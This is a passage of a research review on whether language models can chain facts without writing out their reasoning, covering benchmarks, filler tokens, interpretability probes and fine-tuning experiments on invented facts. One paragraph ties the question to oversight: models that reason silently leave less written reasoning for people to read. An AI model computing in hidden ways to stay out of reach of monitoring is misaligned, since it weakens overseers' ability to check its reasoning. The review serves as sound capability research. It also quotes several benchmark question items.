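The order of events is weaker evidence than the missing link. If a model learned to answer the two single-hop questions and the combined question in random order, it would learn the combined one last a third of the time. Training text also tends to state single facts more often than their combinations, so a model would probably learn the single facts first even if it later memorised the chain. The OLMo cases are convincing because they have the right order and also rule out memorisation of the pair. But there were only a few, so a lucky guess at a late checkpoint matters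 more. They show that latent reasoning can emerge during ordinary pretraining, but not how common it is.

Another study, *Physics of Language Models*, suggests that it would be rare in a model of this size. The study tests whether models can work out someone's year of birth from a statement that this person was born in the same year as somebody else. The model has to identify the other person, then retrieve that person's birth year. Even in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, models had only begun to do this without writing out the intermediate step. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. Results were much the same with other wordings, answer formats and kinds of two-hop question.

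### Shortcuts the filters could miss

For most of the other models, Yang and colleagues had to use public corpora as a proxy for the training data. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish their full training data, and the 4.8 billion documents in the public corpora can't include all of it. A pair that never appears together in those documents may still appear together in a book or on a web page that only the company used. A search can also miss a pair if the text uses a nickname or another language.

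Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, think that filtering text on this scale is too difficult to allow strong conclusions about how much models rely on memorisation. They also warn that an artificial test can make models fail at something they can do under more normal conditions, just as a test that allows shortcuts can make them appear to combine facts when they don't.

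Missed documents are unlikely to change the result for years much, because they would make the score too high and it is only 5%. They are a bigger concern for the country questions, but they would have to be common to explain a score above 80%. A pair that never appears together in 4.8 billion documents is probably rare elsewhere too, and a model may not learn a strong link from an occasional mention. The country results are therefore good evidence that some models can combine facts about entities they have rarely or never seen mentioned with the answer.

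A model could still guess the first hop from a name. Shalev and colleagues found that even invented names raise the scores of particular countries. If a surname sounds Italian, a model might guess that its owner was born in Italy, pass the single-hop check, and use Italy to answer the combined question. This would not be a shortcut as defined here, because the answer still depends on the bridge entity, but the test would count the guess as a known fact. Years are much harder to guess from a name, which might explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question.

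The 41 models are also out of date. GPT-4o, for example, came out in May 2024. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports much better results for later models, but it uses a new set of questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on SOCRATES.

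## Whether more capable models close the gap without writing steps

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that future language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. This was reasonable at the time, because Press and colleagues had recently reported that larger GPT-3 models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. A lasting limit would also matter for oversight, because people can read the reasoning that models write out. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models can't take even two steps without writing them out, they will probably have to write out their reasoning on many complex tasks.

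Gao turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts. The first, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, asked whether by 2026 any model could immediately add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death. The second, harder question asked whether a model could name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

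In the first question, a model can look up the two facts in parallel and only the addition depends on earlier results, so the question isn't strictly a chain. The harder question does end with a hop, because the model can't look up the element until it has the sum.

Gao's rules required a recognisable transformer, and nobody could have trained it on questions of this kind or put examples of them in the prompt. In the comments Gao also asked for close to 99% accuracy on similar questions, with

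P(combined answer right) ≈ P(facts right) × P(arithmetic right)

If both terms on the right are 99%, their product is 98%. Gao would have accepted 96%, but wrote that 70% would mean something was wrong.

### Questions chained through numbers

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested newer models in January 2026, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. The questions use numbers to connect unrelated facts. A chain can start with an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. In the next hop, that number identifies an element, a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 plus the number. A third hop might lead to the state's motto or the day of the month on which the winner was born.

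For example, a question could ask for the motto of the state whose place in that order equals the atomic number of neon. Neon's atomic number is 10, the tenth state was Virginia, and Virginia's motto is "Sic semper tyrannis". Hardly anyone writes about neon and Virginia's motto together, so a model has had little chance to learn a direct link.

Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers and intermediate values, so that always guessing the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that is presumably decent at guessing, scored very low, which suggests that guessing adds little to a model's score.

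Two checks on Claude Opus 4.5 showed that the questions were fair. It correctly answered 99.7% of the single hops, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Greenblatt didn't report these checks for the other models. An older model may fail some questions because it hasn't learned one of the facts, and those failures shouldn't count toward the compositionality gap.

Models had to answer without writing any words first. Greenblatt also ran the test with the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. Such content-free text is called filler tokens.

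| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, which is no better than guessing. On two hops, Opus 4 scored roughly three times as high as GPT-4, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Opus 4. In many of the two-hop questions, the bridge entity is a number, which may identify a year. That makes the two-hop scores more impressive, since the best models Yang and colleagues tested on SOCRATES scored only 5% when the bridge was a year.

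However, Opus 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4. Scores also depended heavily on which facts the questions used. On a subset of two-hop questions with better-known facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Greenblatt tentatively attributes this to Gemini's unusually good recall of award winners, which the subset left out. Gemini's 60% is therefore specific to these questions in January 2026, and a different selection could have closed much of the gap between the two models.

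### Where the chains break

No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. This is more surprising than it looks. Suppose a model manages each join between two hops with the same probability, q. A two-hop question has one join, a three-hop question has two and a four-hop question has three, so the scores should be

q, q², q³

With filler, Gemini's two-hop score gives q = 0.60, which predicts 36% on three hops, and the actual score was 34%. Without filler, the prediction is 21% and the score was 18%. Up to three hops, then, the model loses about the same proportion of questions at each join. If that continued, it would score 22% on four hops with filler, which is far above what Greenblatt found.

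This would make sense if the model can fit two joins into its layers but usually not three. The calculation is rough because longer chains use a different mix of question types, and some of their links, such as the number of counties in a state, may be harder to recall.

Another of Greenblatt's tests separates chaining from recall. Opus 4.5 received a table of all the possible facts for each hop, such as the winner of the physics prize in each year, so it only had to look up one entry after another. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered all of the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

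Opus 4.5 can therefore do at least three look-ups in sequence without writing anything. It has trouble when it must recall the facts from its weights instead of reading them from tables in the prompt. Biran and colleagues' account predicts this, because a fact in the weights is available only at the layers that store it, while many layers can use attention to read a table. But with the tables, the model also doesn't have to rely on weak or uncertain recall, which could explain the improvement equally well.

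Greenblatt also asked models to add up the answers to several separate questions. They did better at adding N facts than at following a chain of N hops, although by less than Greenblatt had expected. Gemini's wrong answers were often close. With six facts to add, it came within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although half the totals were above 288. It could hardly do this without using most of the facts, so counting only right answers would understate how much it combined them.

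### Was Gemini really not reasoning?

The highest scores are less certain than the others because they come from Gemini 3 Pro, which has no setting to turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, gave it 20 worked examples to discourage reasoning, and marked an answer wrong if any reasoning came back with it. But the service that relayed the answers might have left out reasoning that took place.

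Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a bit less than 10%. If Gemini had been reasoning this way, it should have done well on four-hop questions, and it didn't. Greenblatt also capped its output at 20 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, and lifting the cap made little difference. The improvement from GPT-4 to Opus 4 doesn't depend on Gemini's scores.

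### What became of the forecast

Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both answered Gao's first question correctly in all 128 attempts, and Opus 4.5 needed no examples in the prompt.

Those 128 attempts count as far fewer than 128 separate tests, because a model that gets a question right once tends to get it right again. The question had also been public for almost three years. Greenblatt's results on similar questions are more useful. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right when the prompt repeated each question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right with filler. These scores show that models can combine facts they are unlikely to have seen together, but they are well below the 96% that Gao would have accepted.

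On the harder question, Gemini 3 Pro was right 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were wrong every time. On similar questions, Gemini scored 36.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%. The extra hop from the sum to the element therefore eliminated more than half of Gemini's correct answers and nearly all of Opus 4.5's.

Greenblatt concludes that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes. That seems right for the first question, at least as originally worded, but is less clear for the harder one. The 80% score came from a prompt with 20 worked examples, which Gao's rules probably exclude. Greenblatt also kept Gemini from reasoning on the harder question by starting its reply differently, and reports that fairly minimal prompts also work. But at the sampling setting Gao specified, Gemini reasoned anyway when given Greenblatt's prompt, which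 invalidates the test. In September 2026, one of Gao's markets was still unresolved, with traders putting the chance of a yes at 68%.

### What filler tokens can add

Counting to 300 can help a model recall who won a Nobel prize, even though the numbers carry no information about the question. The model runs every token, including this filler, through all its layers, and each position can use attention to read the question and the filler before it. Filler therefore gives the model many more positions at which to compute. It could retrieve one fact at one position and another at a second, or make several attempts at the same fact.

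Filler can't give the model a longer sequence of steps. Layer 20 at one position can read only what earlier layers produced at the positions before it, however many of them there are. In an ordinary transformer with L layers, the longest series of layer computations between question and answer is therefore

L with any amount of filler

(n + 1) × L with n tokens of written reasoning

Writing out its reasoning lets a model do more steps in sequence, because each written token carries a result from a late layer back to the first layer. A filler token can't do this because it is the same whatever the model has computed.

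One reader of Greenblatt's post took the 60% to be a score for a forward pass without filler. Greenblatt replied that a score with filler still counts as a single forward pass, because the extra tokens are fixed in advance and irrelevant. That fits how people use the term in this debate, since the model writes no intermediate text and its computation is wider but no deeper. The scores without filler are still the better measure of what a model does with an ordinary question, and Gemini 3 Pro's are 14 to 16 points lower.

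Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler, such as a row of dots. Unlike filler, a repeat also lets the model process the start of the question with the end already in context.

### What models compute over the dots

Greenblatt's results come from the outside, since Google and Anthropic don't release the weights of these models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they answered with filler in the prompt. They used four tasks:

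| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact and add a given number | 54% → 72% | Not reported |
| Recall two atomic numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Name a letter in an unnamed capital or element | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations given in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

(Kimi K2 had an easier version of the equations.)

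Only the third task is a two-hop question in the usual sense. For example, the model might have to recall the capital of the Indian state of Haryana and then give the last letter of the capital's name. The filler helped both models on this task, but the largest gain was on the equations, which don't require them to recall any facts. DeepSeek V3 gained least on adding two facts. Counting as filler turned 9% of the answers on that task from wrong to right, but it must also have turned many from right to wrong, because the overall gain was small.

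The type of filler mattered little as long as it was regular. Dots, numbers and the alphabet all worked, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help at all, which is expected because computation at those positions can't use text that comes later. Not every large model benefits much. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

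Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens at the filler positions. When DeepSeek V3 correctly answered questions such as the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first number was most readable at the first few dots and the second at later dots. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In the letter task, the unnamed city or element was among the two highest-ranked words, in English or Chinese, for 67% of DeepSeek V3's correct answers and 62% of Kimi K2's. A Jacobian lens showed the numbers at the same places in DeepSeek V3, so this pattern isn't specific to the logit lens.

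When the model got the sum wrong, both atomic numbers were still readable but their sum was not. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model had retrieved the facts and failed to combine them. The missing sum is weak evidence for this, because if the model had ranked the right sum first just before answering, it would usually have given it. The two readable numbers are stronger evidence, because they show that many failures happen after the model recalls the facts. In contrast, Yao and colleagues often couldn't find the bridge entity at all when their smaller models failed.

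### Moving the dots from one question to another

Brauer and colleagues tested whether the models use what appears at the dots. They ran DeepSeek V3 on two questions that add the same number to different facts, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93 and the atomic number of silicon plus 93. They then replaced what later positions can read from the dots in one run with the corresponding information from the other, leaving the question itself unchanged.

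After the transplant with 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs for the second question, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the transplanted answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6% of cases. The content of the dots clearly affects the answer. In most cases, though, either the second question still has a stronger influence or the transplant disrupts the model's answer without producing the transplanted one.

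This doesn't show that the model derives the answer from the fact. Both questions add 93, so the dots from the first may hold its finished sum as well as Mozart's age, and the second run could copy that sum. Transplanting dots between questions that add different numbers would distinguish copying from adding. If the model took Mozart's age from the dots and added the second question's number, the result would match neither question's answer.

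The two-fact task comes closer to isolating the facts. The two questions shared one element and differed in the other. Brauer and colleagues transplanted only the 12 of 53 positions where the lens often showed the number that differed, and this produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all the dots. Transplanting the other 41 had little effect and never replaced the answer. For the second number, the matching positions produced 85%. The sum becomes readable mainly at the end, so the model is probably using the separate numbers, although some of these positions may also hold traces of the sum.

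### Silent steps and written ones

The dots might act as an invisible chain of thought, with one step at each dot. Brauer and colleagues compared the dots with written reasoning on the equations, using 500 examples without filler, 500 with 25 dots and 500 with written reasoning.

Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the whole chain at the answer position, with the starting values readable in earlier layers and the result in later ones. With dots as filler, the same values appeared in the same order of layers, but spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value became readable just before the model wrote it. The computation over the dots therefore looks much more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation, as expected from the limit on depth. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on one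 task.

The pattern supports the view that models work out steps in order through their layers, at least for arithmetic. It is weaker evidence about questions that chain facts together, because answering those also depends on where the model stores each fact.

Filler can also help a model trained to reason in writing. With its written reasoning switched off, Kimi K2.5 improved from 39% to 48% on adding two facts and from 31% to 46% on the equations when given filler. It could also produce the filler itself, which takes a new forward pass for each dot. But if it writes the same dots whatever the question, they carry no result from one pass to the next, so the limit on depth does not change.

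### Models from later in 2026

The best models improved again within months of Greenblatt's test. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how much 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, could do without written reasoning. Their measure is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. This time doubled roughly every year and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5. They expected it to reach about seven minutes by 2028.

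OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed that in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model came close to the top of the scale. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. The benchmarks cover much more than chains of facts, but Astra did much better on those that require steps in sequence, including one that chains look-ups.

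The most direct evidence on chains of facts is an informal test by Rohan Subramani, also from September 2026. It compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, running each at least 20 times, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens on any attempt. Four of the prompts form a series of increasing length. To answer the shortest, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The longer ones describe Belgrade instead of naming it, so the model has to identify the city first.

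| The chain starts from | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube, and its farthest-downstream capital | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, and its longest river | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein, and the city of Einstein's birth | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Each version contains all of the one above it, so each drop in accuracy shows the effect of the added hop. The last hop is the most informative because Einstein's birthplace is a well-known fact that Astra can surely recall, yet having to supply it cut accuracy from 62% to 20%. The length of the chain seems to be the problem here.

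Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that guessed among the seven matching elements would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 20% on the longest chain, which is four right answers out of 20, could therefore be luck. Accuracy falls as the description of the city gets longer, which suggests that the model isn't skipping the geography and guessing from the few airports named after inventors. Subramani invented many of the questions for this test, so Astra is unlikely to have seen those in training.

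Subramani roughly estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. That is well beyond Greenblatt's results from January, when every model failed at four hops. The two sets of questions differ, and 24 prompts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The results are also for models as of September 2026, and later models may do better.

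### More layers, or the same layers again

It is unclear why Astra improved so much. Fortune (2026) reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth". Models with this design, also called looped transformers, pass their hidden states through the same layers several times before writing a token. Subramani suggests that this would especially help with chains of facts, because it gives the model several chances to retrieve what its early layers store.

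Looping is similar to Biran and colleagues' back-patching, except that a looped model would automatically send late results back to earlier layers, so no one would need to search for the right pair of layers. The hidden state can also carry far more information than a single written word. If looping does explain the improvement, that would be good evidence that earlier models often failed because they identified the bridge entity at too late a layer.

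But the evidence for this is weak. Subramani notes that OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. Raschka's article on looped transformers still treats the accounts of Astra's design as rumours. According to Sify, Raschka also considers the link between looping and hidden reasoning much weaker than some headlines suggest. Even without a loop, better training could have made Astra recall facts earlier or more strongly, leaving more layers for later hops.

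A looped model runs the same layers more than once in a single pass, so the pass is deeper than the number of separate layers suggests. Its answers still count as latent reasoning because it writes no intermediate text. But scores like Subramani's can't show whether an ordinary transformer would reach five hops if it were capable enough. A fairer test would be to train two models on the same text, one looped and one not, and compare them at equal depth on facts they both know.

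## Whether models can combine facts they were taught separately

When a model connects neon to Virginia's motto, nobody outside the company that trained it can check whether a web page in its training data already linked the two. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing facts and training a model on them, because they then know every sentence in which each fact appeared. If no sentence contained both ends of a chain, and the model still connects them more often than chance, it has almost certainly gone through the bridge entity.

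### Two invented facts in separate documents

In a paper first released in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on facts about imaginary couples. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is which city Russ's spouse was born in.

The experiment used 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the models trained on the two single facts and on the two-hop question, answered once immediately and once with the steps written out. These examples were meant to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 chains, the models trained only on the single facts, each in its own document, and were tested on the two-hop questions. Every question appeared in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact rather than a particular sentence.

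Success on this test would be strong evidence that models can combine facts they were taught separately. The researchers invented the couples and cities, so no web page could have linked Russ to Showing, and the training documents didn't link them either. The researchers also limited the open models to valid answers and rejected any answer that named the spouse. Failure would be weaker evidence that models can't combine the facts, because they might have learned them badly.

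They hadn't. Llama 3 8B answered the single-hop questions perfectly, and most of the new two-hop questions when it wrote out the steps. When it had to answer at once, its accuracy was 0%. The other three models showed the same pattern, with good accuracy in writing and chance-level accuracy without it. (GPT-4o did worse in writing than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, possibly because of how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works.)

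A count of right answers could miss a model that had half worked out the city. For Llama and Qwen, Balesni and colleagues therefore also compared two losses, where a loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer:

advantage = loss(another chain's city) − loss(right city)

If the models had made any progress towards combining the facts, they should have given the right city a higher probability than a random one. The right city was hardly more likely than a random one throughout training.

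Balesni and colleagues also tried to fix this failure. The second hop may fail because its fact is stored in layers the model has already passed, so they trained Llama to store first-hop facts in earlier layers and second-hop facts in later ones. This lowered the loss slightly but left it close to chance. In another attempt, they rewarded the model for making the spouse's name readable in its hidden states. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones. They acknowledge that the reward also did not depend on whether the model used the name for the second hop.

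### Easier conditions

The same study then made the task easier in three ways. Without a chain of thought, Llama 3 8B scored as follows:

| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | 0% |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above zero |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above zero |
| One invented and one real, learned separately | About 20% |

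Training on both facts in one document helped, but it also made the shortcut possible again. Russ now appears shortly before Showing in the text, so the model can learn to link the two names directly. Balesni and colleagues suggest this explanation. When they put other material between the two facts, details about the couple's height and hobbies made little difference, but facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten reduced it to chance. Even with ten, the loss remained better than chance.

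The result with three other couples is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem. A model that had learned only which cities appear in the same document as Russ could guess among those four and be right about a quarter of the time. Its accuracy would have to exceed a quarter, rather than just the much lower rate for guessing among all the cities, to show that it had used the marriage to find the answer.

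The prompt condition used no fine-tuning. The prompt listed the facts about 11 couples in random order, and the model had to answer a question about one of the couples. As with Greenblatt's tables, the model could read the facts instead of recalling them.

In the last and most informative condition, the researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts linking people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, which combined an invented fact with one from the model's original training, such as who created Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language. They built 17 datasets, each with about 20 invented facts, and tested 63 types of question. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out intermediate steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions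 correctly.

That average includes questions for which the model didn't know the second fact. If it could succeed only when it knew both, its success rate on those questions was roughly

0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 0.31

or a little less if some of the answers were lucky guesses. Llama therefore combined the facts on perhaps three in ten of the questions where it could have, compared with none when both facts were invented. Preliminary tests suggested that differences in learning rate, length of training or number of wordings did not explain the contrast.

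Balesni and colleagues consider shortcuts impossible here. This is convincing for programming languages, since nothing about Nadia's name suggests Scala, but less certain for countries of birth, which a model can sometimes guess from a name. One of their examples pairs someone named Virtanen, a common Finnish surname, with Finland. Accuracy also varied a good deal between kinds of entity.

### Why the "curse" became a lesson

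The 2024 version did not include the experiment with one real fact. It concluded that language models "lack a general capability for latent multihop reasoning" and compared the failure to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" can't answer when the question goes from B to A. It also tested nine well-known models on real facts, using questions from Biran and colleagues. Without a chain of thought, the models answered no questions correctly in more than half of the categories.

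That second result is only limited evidence for the curse. Each model received 1,500 questions, and the researchers then dropped those that relied on a fact the model didn't know. Some categories may have had so few questions left that even a model that could sometimes combine the facts would probably have scored zero.

The 2025 version added an experiment with one real fact, and the result contradicted the general claim. A model that can connect Nadia to the creator of Scala has some ability to combine facts it learned separately. The revised paper says that the results "unequivocally show that LLMs are capable of latent two-hop reasoning", and its new title refers to lessons instead of a curse. The original failure still holds, but only when both facts are invented and the model learned them through fine-tuning.

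### Nine ways of adding practice

Fine-tuning comes at the end of training, when a model already has established ways of storing and using facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* avoids this complication by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person has a birthday, a city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of Zinedine's friend. The models could answer such questions only about people covered by added text that combined facts.

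The researchers divided the people into two groups, with each person's friends and enemies all in the same group as that person. The training text included all the biographies but gave combined examples only for the first group. Some combined examples named the friend, and others gave the birthday of Zinedine's friend without saying who the friend was. The examples also came in two formats, ordinary sentences and bare triples of subject, relation and value. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions about three quarters of the first group and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the second group.

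With no added text, a GPT-2 model that knew 97% of the single facts about the second group got about 1% of the two-hop questions right. These are the results for the nine kinds of added text:

| Text added for the first group | Two hops, first group | Two hops, second group | One hop, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
| Sentences, friend unnamed | 54% | 1% | 75% |
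| Sentences, friend named | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Triples, friend unnamed | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Triples, friend named | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Triples of both kinds | 69% | 1% | 48% |
| Sentences of both kinds | 68% | 1% | 79% |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 76% | 1% | 82% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% | 80% |

Forgetting could explain the failures in some rows, where the model could no longer recall many of the single facts about the second group. But it could still recall at least 75% of them in six of the nine rows. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Llama-style model, one version recalled 99% of the second group's single facts but answered only 1% of the two-hop questions correctly.

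Examples that named the friend were useless on their own. If the text gives a date after "Zinedine's friend is Thierry, born on", the model can predict the date from Thierry's name in one hop. When the text leaves Thierry out, the model has to get from Zinedine to the date some other way.

The model may not be reasoning when it answers this way. An example that leaves Thierry out states the answer to a two-hop question, and the model could store that answer as one more fact about Zinedine. The model had not practised answering the test questions during fine-tuning, but the earlier text may already have contained the combined facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* suggests that the added text produces associations tied to particular people rather than a general ability to combine facts. The three-hop scores never rose above 2%, even for the first group, which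 fits this suggestion.

The 76% is therefore poor evidence that practice teaches latent reasoning. The scores near 1% are more useful, because the models were trained on these facts from the beginning, in five wordings each, and could recall them. Neither late teaching nor poor learning explains the failure. But even the largest model in the study had only about a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, and it was trained only on text about this invented world.

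### When the facts are in the prompt

When a prompt supplies both facts, a model's failure can't be due to not having stored them. The birth-year task in *Physics of Language Models* supplies both, and the model has to work out who was born in the same year as a given person. The prompt gives three years, so a model that picks one at random is right 33.3% of the time.

The test covered models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, both transformers and several designs that replace attention with a compact running memory. All of them scored at least 99% on a similar task that needed only one hop. On the two-hop task, the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, and all the other models scored within five points of the guessing rate.

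A score of 50% could mean that the model works out the answer to a quarter of the questions and guesses the rest:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50

The result could also mean that the model can usually rule out one of the three years but can't choose between the other two. Either way, the signal is weak for a task of about 100 tokens that doesn't require the model to remember anything from training.

This seems to conflict with the success of Llama 3 8B when Balesni's team put facts about 11 couples in the prompt, and even more with Greenblatt's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could follow two or three hops through tables without an error. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* also cites earlier work to argue that models can combine facts in a prompt even when they fail to combine the same kinds of fact from memory.

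Differences in training probably explain much of the conflict. The models in *Physics of Language Models* had no instruction tuning or other post-training, and the paper notes that Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Opus 4.5 presumably had far more training still. If the ability to combine facts in a prompt develops late in training, the paper's models would be just beginning to show it, while the others would be well past that point. *Physics of Language Models* acknowledges that larger models trained on more data may do much better, and recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

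The studies also set different standards for success. For the imaginary couples, any accuracy above zero counted. With 11 cities in the prompt, though, a model that named one at random would be right about 9% of the time. In the birth-year task, only accuracy above the level expected from guessing among the years in the prompt counts, so the same behaviour could count as success in one study and failure in the other.

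Some models fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. A model that fails to combine facts from memory may therefore not have learned to chain two facts, and the way it stored them may not be the cause. An inability to chain facts can't explain Llama's 0% on imaginary couples, however, because the same model could connect Nadia to the creator of Scala.

### Stored differently, or never practised

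One explanation is that a model stores facts it learns late, from a few thousand documents, differently from facts it sees throughout pretraining. Balesni and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the two roles of the bridge entity. When the model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. Training doesn't make the internal state for one role work in the other. The experiments in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* fit this idea, since replacing the output state with the input state improved two-hop answers.

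Other evidence also suggests that a model can recall a fact without being able to use it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which help a model draw new conclusions, from "inert" ones, which it can only recall. Recall predicted a fact's usefulness less well than how easily a simple linear method could read the fact from the model before fine-tuning. The study tested statistical guesses from known facts rather than chains of facts, so its support is only indirect. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports much higher scores on real facts, and likewise notes that facts from fine-tuning seem to behave differently.

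The rival explanation is that models can combine real facts because their training text has already combined those facts with others. This practice might also explain the high SOCRATES scores on questions where the bridge is a country.

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) trained small models on fictional profiles and found that the models could answer a new two-hop question only if they had seen its first fact as the first hop of some other question and its second fact as the second hop of another. The amount of information the models could hold also suggested that they learned each fact twice, once for each position. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, similarly report from symbolic experiments that a standard transformer almost never correctly answers a two-hop question if its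 bridge entity was absent from the two-hop training examples.

Neither explanation works in its simplest form. Llama learned the invented fact that Nadia loves Scala late, and no combined example had included it, but the model could still use it as a first hop. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, show that a new fact can also serve as the second hop. They taught the open model OLMo 7B either that an invented person lives in Tokyo or that this person is Tokyo's mayor. The first fact lets the model work out which language people speak in the person's city, and the second lets it name the mayor of the city where Sensoji temple is.

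The researchers measured success by how many wrong answers the model ranked above the right one. Before fine-tuning, the average was about 9, as expected from guessing among 20 options. Afterwards, it was 0 when the new fact was the first hop and 1.8 when it was the second. Keeping the first 24 layers unchanged during fine-tuning stopped the model from using new facts as first hops, and keeping the last eight unchanged stopped it from using them as second hops. In both cases, it could still recall the facts directly. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore stored each fact in both parts of the model. A missing second copy explains some failures of knowledge editing, but it is unlikely to explain the failure with imaginary couples.

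In all of these successes, the bridge was something the model already knew well, such as Tokyo or Scala. In the failures, it was a person like Hay, whom the model knew from two facts. Success may therefore depend on how familiar the bridge is rather than on whether one of the facts is real. This would still fit both explanations, because pretraining gives a model a rich representation of Tokyo and a lot of practice using Tokyo to get from one fact to another.

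### Practice with an invented rule

Another experiment by Feng and colleagues comes closer to distinguishing between the two explanations. They assigned an animal to each of several cities and invented two verbs, "dax" and "wug". If Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained models on both kinds of sentence for some people, then on only the "dax" sentences for new people, and tested whether the models could supply the right animals for the new people.

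The models learned all the sentences in every case, but they did much better when the original "dax" sentences came before the "wug" sentences, or were mixed with them, than when the "wug" sentences came first. Feng and colleagues explain that if a model has already learned that John Doe goes with Tokyo when it is trained on the text about the tiger, it can learn to get from Tokyo to the tiger, but otherwise it can only memorise that John Doe goes with the tiger.

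To check this, they isolated the change that the "wug" sentences had made to a model's weights and added it to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people:

new weights = weights after the different cities + (weights after "wug" − weights before "wug")

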